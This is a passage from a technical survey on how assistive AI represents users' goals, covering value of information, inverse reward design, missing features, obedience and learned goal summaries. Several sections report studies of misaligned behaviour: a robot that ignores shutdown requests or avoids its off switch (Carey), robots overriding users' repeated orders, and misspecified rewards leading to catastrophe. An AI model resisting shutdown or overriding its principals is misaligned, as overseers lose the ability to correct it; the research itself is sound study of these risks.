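The first user now prefers the new batch and the second does not. If the two users are equally likely, a robot that cannot tell them apart should still make 90 paperclips, worth 72 on average. A robot that can tell them apart averages 74. So if the user revealed last week which of the two they were, and the robot discarded that information as useless, it now loses 2 on average. A robot that stored only the label "wants paperclips" does even worse, because it cannot work out what the new batch is worth to the class.

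The loss from the one-bit summary with its boundary at one half also rises, from under 0.3 to 1.25. A robot using that summary still earns 67.5, because the new batch is not the best choice on average for either half, but a robot that knew θ exactly could now earn 68.75 instead of 67.8.

The machine also changes how users should teach. Suppose the robot makes 90 staples after seeing the user make two staples, 90 paperclips after two paperclips, and the new batch after one of each. The user should then make one of each for any θ from 51/122 to 41/62, or about 0.42 to 0.66. A user with θ = 0.6, who used to make two paperclips, now makes one of each. A robot that still assumes the old human policy would conclude that this user's θ lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

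A new option can also make an old distinction worthless. Before the machine arrived, a robot that had to choose for a user with θ = 0.45 or θ = 0.65, each equally likely, would have gained 4.25 by learning which. Both users prefer the new batch to anything else, so the answer is now worth nothing. (All these figures follow from the payoffs of the original game.)

In *Making Information More Valuable*, Whitmeyer (2022) worked out when a new action raises the value of information for every prior and every source of evidence. A single new action does this only if it takes over as the best choice from just one of the old actions. In the paper's example, a doctor can put an injured hand in a cast or leave it alone. If the doctor may also operate, which is best only when a displaced fracture is very likely, information becomes more valuable. If the doctor may instead prescribe gentle exercises,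 which are tolerable for both sprains and fractures, weak evidence can become worthless because the exercises remain the best choice whatever it shows. The office machine takes over from all three old batches, so it makes some distinctions more valuable and others less.

### Why no merger is safe for every decision

Blackwell's theorem, a classic result in statistics, gives the condition under which one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) states that source A is at least as good as source B, whatever the rewards and the prior, exactly when someone with A's output could imitate B by adding noise to it. For example, a sharp photograph is at least as good as a blurred copy, since anyone can blur the sharp one. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* gives a stronger version,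 in which the prior and the set of actions are fixed and only the rewards vary.

Let A be the user's exact goal and B the class that contains it. Anyone who knows the goal can work out the class. If the class contains more than one goal, knowing the class is not enough to work out the goal, so B cannot imitate A. The theorem then implies that, in some decision, a robot that knows the goal does better than one that knows only the class.

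Applying Blackwell's theorem to an assistant takes one further step, because the theorem lets the rewards vary freely, while the user's goal fixes them and only the options can change. If two goals rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, a designer can make merging the goals reduce the user's reward by offering the robot only those two outcomes. For example, users with θ = 0.60 and θ = 0.62 have nearly identical goals, but if the choice is between 39 paperclips and 61 staples, the first prefers the staples (24.4 to 23.4) and the second the paperclips (24.2 to 23.2).

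If two goals rank every outcome and every gamble in the same order, their rewards differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. The constant never matters if every option receives it, but the scale can matter when the robot must weigh these goals against a third. So merging goals that differ by more than a constant makes the robot choose worse in some decision problem, although that problem may never arise.

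Merging goals can also mislead a robot that is choosing what to ask. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, recast as a choice of questions, three goals have probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. No action satisfies the first goal, action A satisfies the second, and action B satisfies the third. The robot merges the first two and may ask one of two questions. Both are equally informative about the merged class, so the robot sees no reason to prefer either. But a robot that tracks all three goals would earn 1/2 on average after asking one question and only 3/8 after asking the other.

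No coarse summary is best for every possible future task. *Natural Abstraction* (2023), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, examines when agents with different reward functions would want to keep the same information about the state of the world. For any way of sorting states into k classes, some reward function makes it the best way to form k classes. Only the finest partition, which merges no states, is at least as good as all others for every reward function. The argument also applies if the hidden state is the user's goal.

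Even for one reward function, the best summary may change completely when the robot gets more memory. Suppose a guest wants one of three drinks and one of four dishes, with all twelve combinations equally likely. The robot can bring one thing, and earns 4 for the right drink or 5 for the right dish. With three classes it should remember the drink, which always earns 4. If it used them for the dishes, two dishes would have to share a class, and guessing between those two would bring its average below 4. With four classes it should remember the dish instead, and it can't get those four classes by splitting the three drink classes.

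The same summary is more often best for different reward functions if they all depend on the same outcomes and the agent's actions affect those outcomes in the same way. In another example from *Natural Abstraction*, an agent can produce any result it wants by matching either of two features of its situation. Matching the first, which has four values, fails 1% of the time, while matching the second, which has five, always works. Under every reward function, the agent does better to track the first feature if it has room for four classes and the second if it has room for five. A designer who knows how future tools will work may therefore find one coarse summary that serves many goals. The analysis covers a single choice by an agent that acts optimally on its summary, and leaves out computing time and learning.

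### When the environment changes

A discarded distinction can begin to matter when the same actions have different effects. Suppose carrying a bowl to the table breaks it 10% of the time. One user values an intact bowl at 10 and a broken one at 0, and another values either at 9. Carrying the bowl is worth 9 on average to both, so a robot that maximises expected reward can merge these goals if nothing else distinguishes them. In a kitchen with a slippery floor, where the bowl breaks half the time, carrying it is worth 5 on average to the first user and 9 to the second. If leaving it on the counter is worth 6 to both, only the second user wants the robot to carry it.

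Some differences between reward functions, such as potential shaping, remain harmless when the environment changes because their effects cancel along any path. Other changes that look similar can become harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward function that attaches a little reward to a useful intermediate step. In its central example, the agent earns a very large reward at the final goal but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the intermediate step earns even a twentieth of the final reward at every time step, the agent does best to stay there forever. A cooking robot with such a reward would keep its chopped vegetables and never make soup. Whether the mistake matters depends on how long the environment lets the agent stay at the intermediate step and how soon it lets the agent return to the final goal.

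An environment can also contain something that never appeared in training. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly, over dirt rather than grass. The engineer writes a reward function and tests it on maps of dirt and grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the engineer never thought about. Any reward for crossing lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the tests don't show which one the engineer wanted.

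Their method treats the written reward function as evidence about the true one. A written function w̃ is likely, given true weights w, if it leads to behaviour in the training environment M̃ that is good by those weights:

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w · φ(ξ)])

Here φ(ξ) counts the features of a path ξ, such as steps on grass. The average is over the paths a robot with reward w̃ would take in training, and β measures how good the engineer is at writing rewards. Training paths contain no lava, so the robot stays as uncertain about the lava weight as it was under its prior.

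The robot has to keep track of how uncertain it is about lava's weight. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average weight is zero, and a robot that kept only the average would take a shortcut across it without asking the engineer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot sampled reward functions from its belief and planned for the worst of them at each step, instead of asking a human. In simulated maps with 5% lava, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally, even when it had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, which merged lava with familiar terrain before the robots could reason about the difference.

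A robot that plans for the worst case avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Its choices also depend on which outcome the designer counts as zero reward, whereas a robot that maximises expected reward acts the same wherever zero is set. In the tests, the average of the features seen in training worked best as the zero point. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward function. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) adds questions about several environments at once, which narrow the robot's belief about the reward function before it plans cautiously under the remaining uncertainty.

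### Features that no candidate goal mentions

A robot cannot learn that lava is bad if none of its candidate goals can represent this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied how much harm such an omission can do. In their model, the user cares about L attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The robot maximises a proxy reward function that depends on only J of these attributes, where J is less than L.

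If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level, because the robot can always give up a little more of that attribute to gain something the proxy counts. The resulting loss may be tolerable. In one of the paper's examples, a recommendation system has four attributes, none of which can fall below zero. The user's utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If the proxy contains only advertising revenue and engagement, the system ends at about 7.1 for each of those two and zero for content diversity and community well-being. The user's utility is then about 14.1, whereas an even split across all four attributes would give 20.

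Under their main theorem, the harm has no such limit if, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Then for any u, any continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits an attribute, and any attribute it omits, there is a threshold B such that if the attribute can fall below B, the robot eventually brings utility down to u or lower. The converse also holds. For example, if the user would trade one attribute for another forever at a rate the resources allow, the set is not compact and the guarantee of harm fails. The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Each further unit of clicks adds less utility for the resources it uses, while the losses in well-being keep growing.

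The theorem is about one fixed proxy, but it also applies to a robot that has finished learning if every goal the robot considers possible omits the same attribute. The average of those goals omits it too, so the robot's remaining uncertainty gives no protection.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give three remedies, with extra assumptions about the smoothness and shape of utility and resources:

- The robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting level. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the robot needs to know what those attributes are, or avoid changing almost anything.
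- The human replaces the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes where a unit of resources currently adds most utility. This guarantees improvement if the robot works slowly enough between updates and doesn't waste resources. Without the second condition, the best guarantee comes from switching the robot off at once.
- The human updates the proxy and the robot holds everything else fixed. If each proxy contains the attributes where resources currently add the most and the least utility, the process converges to the best possible state.

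The last result shows that a robot can do well with a two-attribute summary at every moment if someone who knows all the attributes keeps choosing new ones.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about very capable agents. Their agent learns its environment and then maximises a fixed reward for outcomes, which its designer specified without that knowledge. Under their conditions, nearly every such reward leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. A robot given random motor commands falls over and does little harm, while a capable robot with the wrong objective may rearrange the world to suit that objective. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold no higher than what an agent with no information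 could achieve.

A description of k bits can convey at most k bits of information about the true reward, so a designer who sorts goals into 1,000 classes and has the robot maximise a fixed reward for the chosen class conveys at most about ten bits. But under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities to the right degree can produce valuable outcomes. The result does not cover an agent that keeps revising its objective as people correct it.

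### Missing features, wrong priors and disobedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares the effects of leaving features out of a robot's model of human preferences and including too many. In each round, a human gives an order, and the robot either obeys or acts on its own estimate of the human's preferences. If its model is correct, a robot that acts on its average estimate never does worse than one that always obeys, and it does better if the human makes mistakes.

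In simulations with ten actions per round, robots with superfluous features obeyed more often than robots with the correct model, and still eventually gained the full benefit of acting on their own judgement. Robots with missing features obeyed too little, and some would have done better by simply following orders. For example, a coffee robot might consider only the size of the cup, with each candidate goal giving size a positive or negative weight. The best cup is then always the largest or the smallest, so when a user orders a medium, the robot treats the order as a mistake, however often the user repeats it.

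Milli and colleagues use this failure to test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each, it checks whether the preferences that best explain that one order would lead it to choose the same action. If they often would not, some feature is probably missing, and the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, this raised the reward of robots with missing features and did no harm to the others. The test relies on the robot using its single best-fitting estimate instead of its full belief. In their repeated game, that estimate also has the advantage that misjudging how noisy the human is doesn't change the robot's actions.

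*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case where merging two actions defeats the test. At every step, a human chooses between a better action and a worse one. The robot's model treats the two as a single action, so it predicts every human choice perfectly and passes the test. But whenever the robot performs that action, it does the worse one. If the better action is shutting down, the robot ignores every request to shut down.

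Carey also shows that a faulty goal space can remove a robot's reason to accept correction. In one example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error and values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, so it prefers that action for both values of θ, and no order or other evidence can change its choice. When θ is 1, this robot causes a loss of 50. That happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases gain at most 2 each, which is too little to make up for this, so the human loses on average whatever orders they give.

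Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to respond. If the designer hard-codes the response, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But this fails if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the switch. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately, and that the robot must have no incentive to remove or avoid it.

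Later work supports the concern. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game shuts down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the human never asks for shutdown needlessly and that the agent knows everything the human has observed. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can secure all five standard properties of a correctable agent in every problem that has an off switch, a catastrophic action and a way for the agent to replace its own rewards with a high constant. Both results are about what an agent has reason to do, so keeping a more detailed belief would not by itself remove the problem.

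### Three ways to prepare

A designer can keep more classes than the current task needs. Suppose the robot records θ to the nearest tenth. After the new machine arrives, its average loss is 0.075, compared with 1.25 for the one-bit summary. The designer can also bound the loss before knowing what the machine will make. If no batch contains over 90 more of one item than of the other, rounding θ by at most 0.05 loses at most 9 on any batch. Extra classes slow down planning, and they don't help if the goal space leaves out a feature.

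For that case, the designer can reserve some probability for the hypothesis that none of the listed goals is right. Suppose this hypothesis starts with a probability of 1%, and that all ten possible orders are equally likely if it is true. An order with a probability of only 1% under every listed goal then multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by ten. One such order raises the hypothesis's probability to about 9%, and a second raises it to about 50%.

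The designer must also specify rewards under this hypothesis. If every action has the same value under it, the hypothesis adds the same amount to each action's expected value and never changes what the robot does. The designer might instead assume that, when none of the listed goals is right, the robot loses 5 by acting on its own and nothing by obeying. If acting gains 1 over obeying under the listed goals, the robot should obey once the probability of "none of these" exceeds one sixth, which happens after the second unexplained order. The 5 is a guess about harms the designer could not list, and a poor guess makes the robot either reckless or useless.

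This remedy works only if the user does something surprising. The user with θ = 0.6 behaves just as a user with a listed goal would, so the robot would not learn from the hypothesis that its classes are too coarse for the new machine. The remedy also would not have helped the robot that confused two actions, since every order looked normal.

The third remedy is to recompute the classes whenever the options or the environment change. This handles the new machine exactly and allows small classes in the meantime. The robot must notice the change before it acts. It also needs the original goal space, so this remedy cannot restore an omitted feature either. Recomputing may take too long when there are too many goals to list. Splitting the current classes instead does not always work, as the example of the guest's drinks and dishes showed.

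The robot also needs its old evidence. If it has kept only the probability of "wants paperclips", it cannot recover whether the user once said 0.6 or 1.0, even with new classes. A designer can avoid this by storing the history separately from the summary used for planning, then running Bayes' rule again with the new classes. The history should contain the original observations, because a log that records two different actions under one name has already lost the distinction between them.

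## What do learned summaries of user goals keep?

Splitting or recomputing classes requires a list of candidate goals, but nobody can list every house a person might build or everything they might ask a chatbot. Designers can instead train a neural network to turn the evidence so far into a short list of numbers. Training adjusts the network to score well on an objective, so designers only indirectly choose what the numbers record, and the summary tends to keep the distinctions that raise the score and lose the others.

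An assistant that plans with a learned summary of the user's goals must be able to predict rewards and the user's behaviour from it. To decide whether to ask or defer, the assistant also needs the summary to preserve the best action and the decision margin. Few training objectives reward a network for keeping all four kinds of information.

### AssistanceZero

In the Minecraft game built by Laidlaw and colleagues, a human and an assistant build a house on a grid of 1,100 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Only the human sees the plan. Each correct placement or break of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

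They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts a network to favour actions that earned more reward. In principle this objective is ideal for learning a summary, because keeping a piece of information helps only if it raises the reward. But most of the assistant's early blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even the best version built only 7.2% of the house.

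AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. Its network has a memory, reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house
- the probability of each action the human might take next
- the expected total reward from now on
- the probability with which the assistant should take each action.

A search algorithm uses these outputs to try sequences of actions. It samples the human's replies from the second output and calculates rewards from the first. Training then adjusts the fourth output to match the actions the search selected.

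With a simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. After training, it did equally well without the search. Adding goal prediction to PPO as an extra training task did not help (the PPO assistant built 2.8% of the house with it and 7.2% without it), so the benefit seems to come from planning with the predictions.

The first output compresses a belief over 10^400 goals into 11,000 probabilities, but leaves out how the locations are related. For example, it gives each wall location an even chance of being oak or stone whether the walls are equally likely to be all oak or all stone, or the human flipped a coin for every block. The omission does not affect the expected reward of placing a block, because the game scores each location separately. But it matters a great deal for learning, because one stone block from the human settles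 every wall location if the walls are all one material, and only that block's location if the human flipped coins.

AssistanceZero can still learn from that block because it runs the whole history through its network again, including any moves simulated during search, instead of updating the 11,000 probabilities directly. The network's weights and memory can represent how blocks go together. In tests with people, the assistant often removed several wrong blocks after the human broke one or two.

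The memory is essential. In one test, the full version built 25.2% of the house, while a version without the memory contributed −0.6% because its mistakes slightly outweighed its help. This comparison doesn't show which goals the memory helps the assistant tell apart.

The objective therefore covers rewards and human behaviour directly, and the best action through search. It is less reliable for margins. To choose which actions to explore, the search rescales their values so that the best seen so far is 1 and the worst is 0. In the shredding example, a choice between 1 and 0.9 and a choice between 1 and −100 would become identical after rescaling. The fourth output is trained on the search's choices, so a designer who wants margins should take them from the values before rescaling.

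The goal predictions have a related weakness, which does not show up in Minecraft because every wrong block loses the same amount. Training scores them by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the truth, regardless of the stakes. In the off-switch game, one plan is worth 1 with probability 0.999 and −2,000 otherwise. If a network gives the loss a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, its average log-likelihood falls by only 0.0036. But the robot would value acting at 0.98 and waiting for the human at 0.95, so it would act without waiting.

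What the network learns about human behaviour depends on the simulated human it trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight, and the two that only maximised reward predicted real people's actions badly and produced the worst assistants. The one they chose combined search with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 building sessions.

They used it to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like language models. The first learned to predict the human's next action without seeing the plan, which preserves human behaviour but not reward. The second started from the first and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant, which preserves which actions the expert chose but not why.

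| | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated human alone | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built one house several times, alone and with different assistants. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and an expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The study is small, but it shows that a summary learned from a simulated human can work with real people.

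### Learning distances between situations

Other methods train the summary to reproduce the bisimulation distance. An early example is deep bisimulation for control (DBC), which Amy Zhang and colleagues published in 2021. It trains an encoder φ, a network that turns an observation such as a camera image into a vector, to make this error small for pairs of situations:

( ‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖ − [ |r₁ − r₂| + γ · W(P₁, P₂) ] )²

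Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards in the two situations, P₁ and P₂ are the predicted distributions of the next vector, and W is the Wasserstein distance between them. Two images of a robot that differ only in the background should get the same vector.

The original bisimulation distance takes the largest difference over all actions. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, explain that this is hard to approximate, so DBC and its successors consider only the actions of the current policy. For an assistant, this removes the margin. If the current policy always keeps the old papers, the user who slightly prefers to keep them and the user who needs them both earn 1. The distance between them is zero, and training pushes their vectors together. (This follows from the definition and is not a result from the paper.)

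Luo and colleagues compared five such methods with two baselines on 34 simulated control tasks. They added distractions such as random numbers or moving backgrounds, making 370 combinations. DBC did worst overall. The best distance-based methods did well, but so did DeepMDP, a baseline with no distance objective, which trains its encoder to predict the next reward and its own next vector. Adding a standard normalisation step raised DeepMDP's score on one hard task from 168 to 926 out of 1,000, while the best distance-based method scored 917.

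They also trained encoders on the distance objective alone. These filtered out some of the distraction, but less than encoders trained only to predict their own next vector did. So prediction probably accounts for much of the success credited to distances. DeepMDP's two predictions also define an approximate information state, so its objective preserves the reward and the behaviour of the whole environment, including any user in it.

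Luo and colleagues measured the filtering with a "denoising factor":

(N − P) / (N + P)

P is the average distance between vectors for situations that differ only in the distraction, and N is the average distance for random pairs. An encoder scores the maximum of 1 if it ignores the distraction completely and separates at least some situations. So it could give a dangerous but rare situation the same vector as an ordinary one and still score 1.

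The distractions in these tests never affect the reward. A user's gesture may not affect the reward either, but it is evidence about the goal. If the designer computes bisimulation distances with the goal visible, the distances won't reflect this evidence, and the encoder would learn to discard the gesture. To keep it, the designer should hide the goal and compare histories, because gestures then help to predict rewards.

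When rewards are rare, training can also map every situation to the same point. The distance between two situations is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest difference in reward, so if training has not yet produced any reward, all distances are zero. For example, if a kitchen robot is rewarded only for serving soup and every training session ends before it does, it would learn to represent the bowl and the mug identically.

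In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the difference in actual rewards with the difference between random draws from two predicted reward distributions. The standard deviation σ of each distribution has a fixed minimum, so the distances cannot all shrink to zero. Even two situations with the same prediction differ by 2σ/√π on average, or about 1.1σ. Their agent explored robot-arm and maze tasks better than recent alternatives.

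However, the random draws add as much distance between the vectors for two identical bowls as between those for a bowl and a mug. Only the reward predictor can make the vectors reflect the difference between a bowl and a mug. It predicts the total reward over several steps, so it can learn to separate the two shortly before serving, if training gets that far.

### Trading bits against reward

Rate-distortion theory, which engineers developed for compressing signals, makes the trade-off explicit. The designer chooses a measure of distortion, meaning the harm done by compression, and minimises

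bits kept + β · distortion

The number of bits a summary keeps is its mutual information with the original, which is how much it narrows down the original on average. A larger β gives a more detailed summary.

In the office-supplies game, the one-bit summary with its boundary at one half earns 67.5. A summary that records which of the three batches is best holds 1.39 bits on average and earns 67.8, the same as knowing θ exactly, so adding more bits would not increase the earnings unless the options changed.

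In 2022 Dilip Arumugam and Benjamin Van Roy applied this trade-off to an agent's model of its environment, so that the agent learns only as much of the model as it needs to plan well. If distortion means lost reward, the objective preserves the best action and gives more weight to mistakes that lose more reward, so it protects against rare disasters better than log-likelihood does. For the plan with the disaster worth −2,000, recording whether the disaster would happen would add only 0.011 bits to the summary on average, because the disaster is so rare. The robot's reward would rise from 0 to about 1, so keeping the distinction is worthwhile for any β above about 0.011.

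Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, adjusts β while the agent learns. The error in the agent's estimated values is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error measures how far that problem is from the real one. The agent starts with a coarse summary and moves to a finer one once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, because more practice with the coarse summary can then help only a little.

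Rosas measures distortion by a bisimulation distance between state-action pairs. The objective therefore preserves each action's rewards and effects, and hence the margins, up to the allowed distortion. In three small tasks, the first summary that gave optimal performance kept 13% to 32% of the original state-action pairs, measured by information content. Exact bisimulation could not merge any states in these tasks, and an exact method that also matches different actions kept 20% to 95%.

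Two features of the method would need to change for hidden goals. First, it averages distortion over situations drawn from a chosen distribution, so it ignores errors in situations that never occur under that distribution. Second, it can treat different actions as equivalent. This works for a walking robot, where "advance the free leg" means the left leg in one state and the right leg in another, because the robot can see which leg is free. An assistant can't see the user's goal, so matching actions in this way would wrongly merge users who want the left button pressed with users who want the right button pressed.

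### Turning each user into a vector

Language models often learn their goals from people who choose between two answers. The usual model of these choices, named after Bradley and Terry, is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

A single reward function r for all users hides differences in what they prefer. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who likes formal answers and another who likes casual ones. A single r fitted to both users rates the two styles about equally and satisfies neither user.

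This compromise differs from the mean reward function because choices show which answer people prefer but not by how much. Suppose 90% of users gain 1 from answer A instead of B, and the other 10% lose 100. On average, A is worse by 9.1. But if everyone chooses the answer that suits them, 90% of the comparisons favour A, and the fitted model gives A a reward about 2.2 (ln 9) higher than B's.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give each user a vector z. An encoder reads a few of the user's choices and produces a normal distribution q over z. A second network then computes the reward of any answer for a given z. Training maximises

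E_q[ log P(choices | z) ] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term rewards predicting the user's choices. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises q for differing from a fixed distribution p, which limits how much z records about the user. On language data with conflicting preferences, the method beat earlier ones by 10% to 25%.

This objective preserves one kind of human behaviour, answers to comparisons, and preserves rewards only as far as those answers reveal them. Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards could have very different scales for different users, which made it harder to train a policy, so they put the rewards on a bounded scale. Like any rescaling of individual goals, this is harmless only if the assistant knows which user it is helping. Otherwise it can distort the margin between actions.

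The penalty determines which differences between users survive. Suppose 95% of users are of one type and 5% of another, the two types disagree on one topic, and everyone answers consistently. Knowing a user's type improves the log-likelihood of each answer on that topic by 0.20 on average, and recording the type in z adds at least 0.20 to the penalty. Recording it therefore pays only if training includes more than one comparison on the topic per user. (This calculation assumes an ideal encoder and gives the penalty its full weight. It is not an experimental result.)

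Changing the minority's share changes both figures equally, so the summary can still keep the preferences of a rare type of user. It may lose preferences about a topic that seldom comes up, even if half of all users care about it. For example, if each user makes 100 comparisons and one comparison in 1,000 concerns warnings about medicines, the network scores best by ignoring that preference, unless it is correlated with a more common one. Safety-related preferences are therefore at risk whenever they are rarely relevant, even if the stakes are high.

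Sometimes z keeps no information about the user's goals. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this failure, known as posterior collapse, in which the reward network does not use z. The paper detects it by reversing all of a user's choices. If the encoder still produces the same z, then z carries no information about what the user prefers. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) also reports collapse in two simulated control environments, but there the encoder's output stopped being a valid number, a numerical failure that is easier to notice.

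Keeping only the mean of z discards even a good encoder's uncertainty. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) does this by setting the variance to zero during evaluation in its version of the method. An assistant that uses only the mean can repeat the mistake of setting the room to 21 degrees for a user who wants either 18 or 24.

A linear model avoids that mistake. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes the standard approach, in which all users share a set of features and each user weights them differently. LoRe (Bose and colleagues, 2025) is one such method. It learns K reward directions and gives each user K weights, as *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) explains. The reward is linear in the weights, so the average weights give the mean reward function, which is enough for an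 assistant that will learn nothing more. Like Poddar's method, LoRe learns from comparisons, so its objective has the same problem with stakes.

The K directions also limit what the model can learn about a user. If none of them distinguishes answers with a warning from answers without one, no choice of weights can express a preference for warnings, however much evidence the user provides. The assistant is then missing a feature, like the coffee robot that considered only the size of the cup.

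Average accuracy can hide such losses, so it helps to report results for unusual users separately. *PAFO* (2026) calculates how often other users agree with each user's choices, calls this the user's support rate, and treats the 15% of users with the lowest rates as the minority. The rate measures how unusual a user is but not how much they stand to lose, so someone with an odd taste in jokes could have the same rate as someone with a rare allergy.

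### Sampling possible goals and deciding whether to ask

An assistant built on a language model can also store candidate goals as sentences, such as "the user wants non-dairy milk". Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use this approach in a system called REVOIR, which treats a conversation as an assistance game:

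1. A language model proposes several possible goals, five in one of the tests, and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. The system scores possible actions against each goal and averages the results.
3. It simulates the user's answers to possible questions, updates its belief after each answer, and estimates how well it could then act.
4. It asks a question only if the expected reward after the answer, less the cost of asking and answering, is higher than the value of acting now.

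REVOIR therefore uses rewards, human behaviour, best actions and margins, at least for the goals it has sampled. In a simulated cooking task, it satisfied 59% of preferences for users it had seen as examples and 56% for new users. A system trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a question-answering test, two alternatives designed to reduce uncertainty about the goal were nearly as accurate as REVOIR with one language model, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections.

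Programs played the users in all of these tests, and real people might answer less helpfully. The small sample of goals is a more basic limit, because five independent draws would include a goal with a probability of 1% only about 5% of the time. Scores in both tests ran from 0 to 1, so a harmful action could not score lower than a useless one. A designer could fix the scoring with a wider scale, and the sampling by asking the language model specifically for goals under which the planned action would be harmful.

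PROUR, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, keeps less. It also samples five possible goals, but it compares only the next actions they imply. If p_k is the distribution over next actions under goal k, and p̄ is the average of the five, the disagreement is

(1/5) · Σ_k KL(p_k ‖ p̄)

PROUR asks the user when disagreement exceeds 0.25. Suppose four goals clearly call for one action and a fifth calls for another. The disagreement is 0.50, so PROUR asks, regardless of whether the wrong action would book a slightly worse seat or cancel the whole trip. Its rule preserves the best action for each goal, but not the reward or the margin by which that action is best.

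If the goals agree but the next action is still uncertain, PROUR checks the facts instead of asking the user. This is useful because most missing information is about facts rather than the user's goal. In 19,022 steps from customer-service tasks, Li and colleagues found that 89% of the gaps concerned facts such as which flights were available, and 11% concerned the user. PROUR completed 28.2% of the tasks, compared with 23.6% for the best earlier method and 17.4% for an agent with no such help.

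An assistant may also need to remember where a prediction came from. *Vision* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper about home assistants, points out that a predicted preference alone does not show whether it rests on the user's own history or on other people's. Suppose the assistant gives a 70% chance that the user wants the blinds closed. If that is because 70% of people always want this and the rest never do, asking once would let the assistant get it right every time. But if this user is known to want it on a random 70% of days, asking about their usual preference would gain nothing. A summary trained only to predict the next choice could give both users the same vector.

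*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to decide whether to ask without giving it an explicit list of goals. The assistant practises with a simulated user and can guess what a question means, answer several interpretations or ask for clarification. Before each conversation it is told the penalty for asking and the penalty for each word, and its reward is its accuracy minus these penalties. It learns to adapt to the penalties, including some it had not seen in training.

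The objective directly rewards only the best action at the current penalty for asking a question. But to choose correctly at every penalty, an assistant must stop asking exactly when the penalty exceeds the gain from an answer. Training with many penalties therefore pushes the network to keep the size of this gain (the value of information), while training with one penalty requires it to know only whether the gain is above or below that penalty. The gain is still measured in accuracy, so a mistake about a medicine counts no more than a mistake about a film.

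## How can a learned summary be checked?

A designer can check a learned summary by measuring how well it predicts rewards and the user's behaviour, by comparing the goals it treats as the same, or by asking the assistant test questions. Any of these checks can expose a fault, but the designer needs a separate test to show that the assistant still asks and defers when it should.

### Measuring prediction errors

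Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, worked out the first kind of check for agents that can see the state of the world. A neural network gives each situation one of a finite number of summaries and learns a small MDP whose states are the summaries. The designer then runs the agent and averages two errors over the steps it takes:

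- L_R, the difference between the real reward and the reward predicted from the summary.
- L_P, the total variation between the real and predicted distributions of the next summary.

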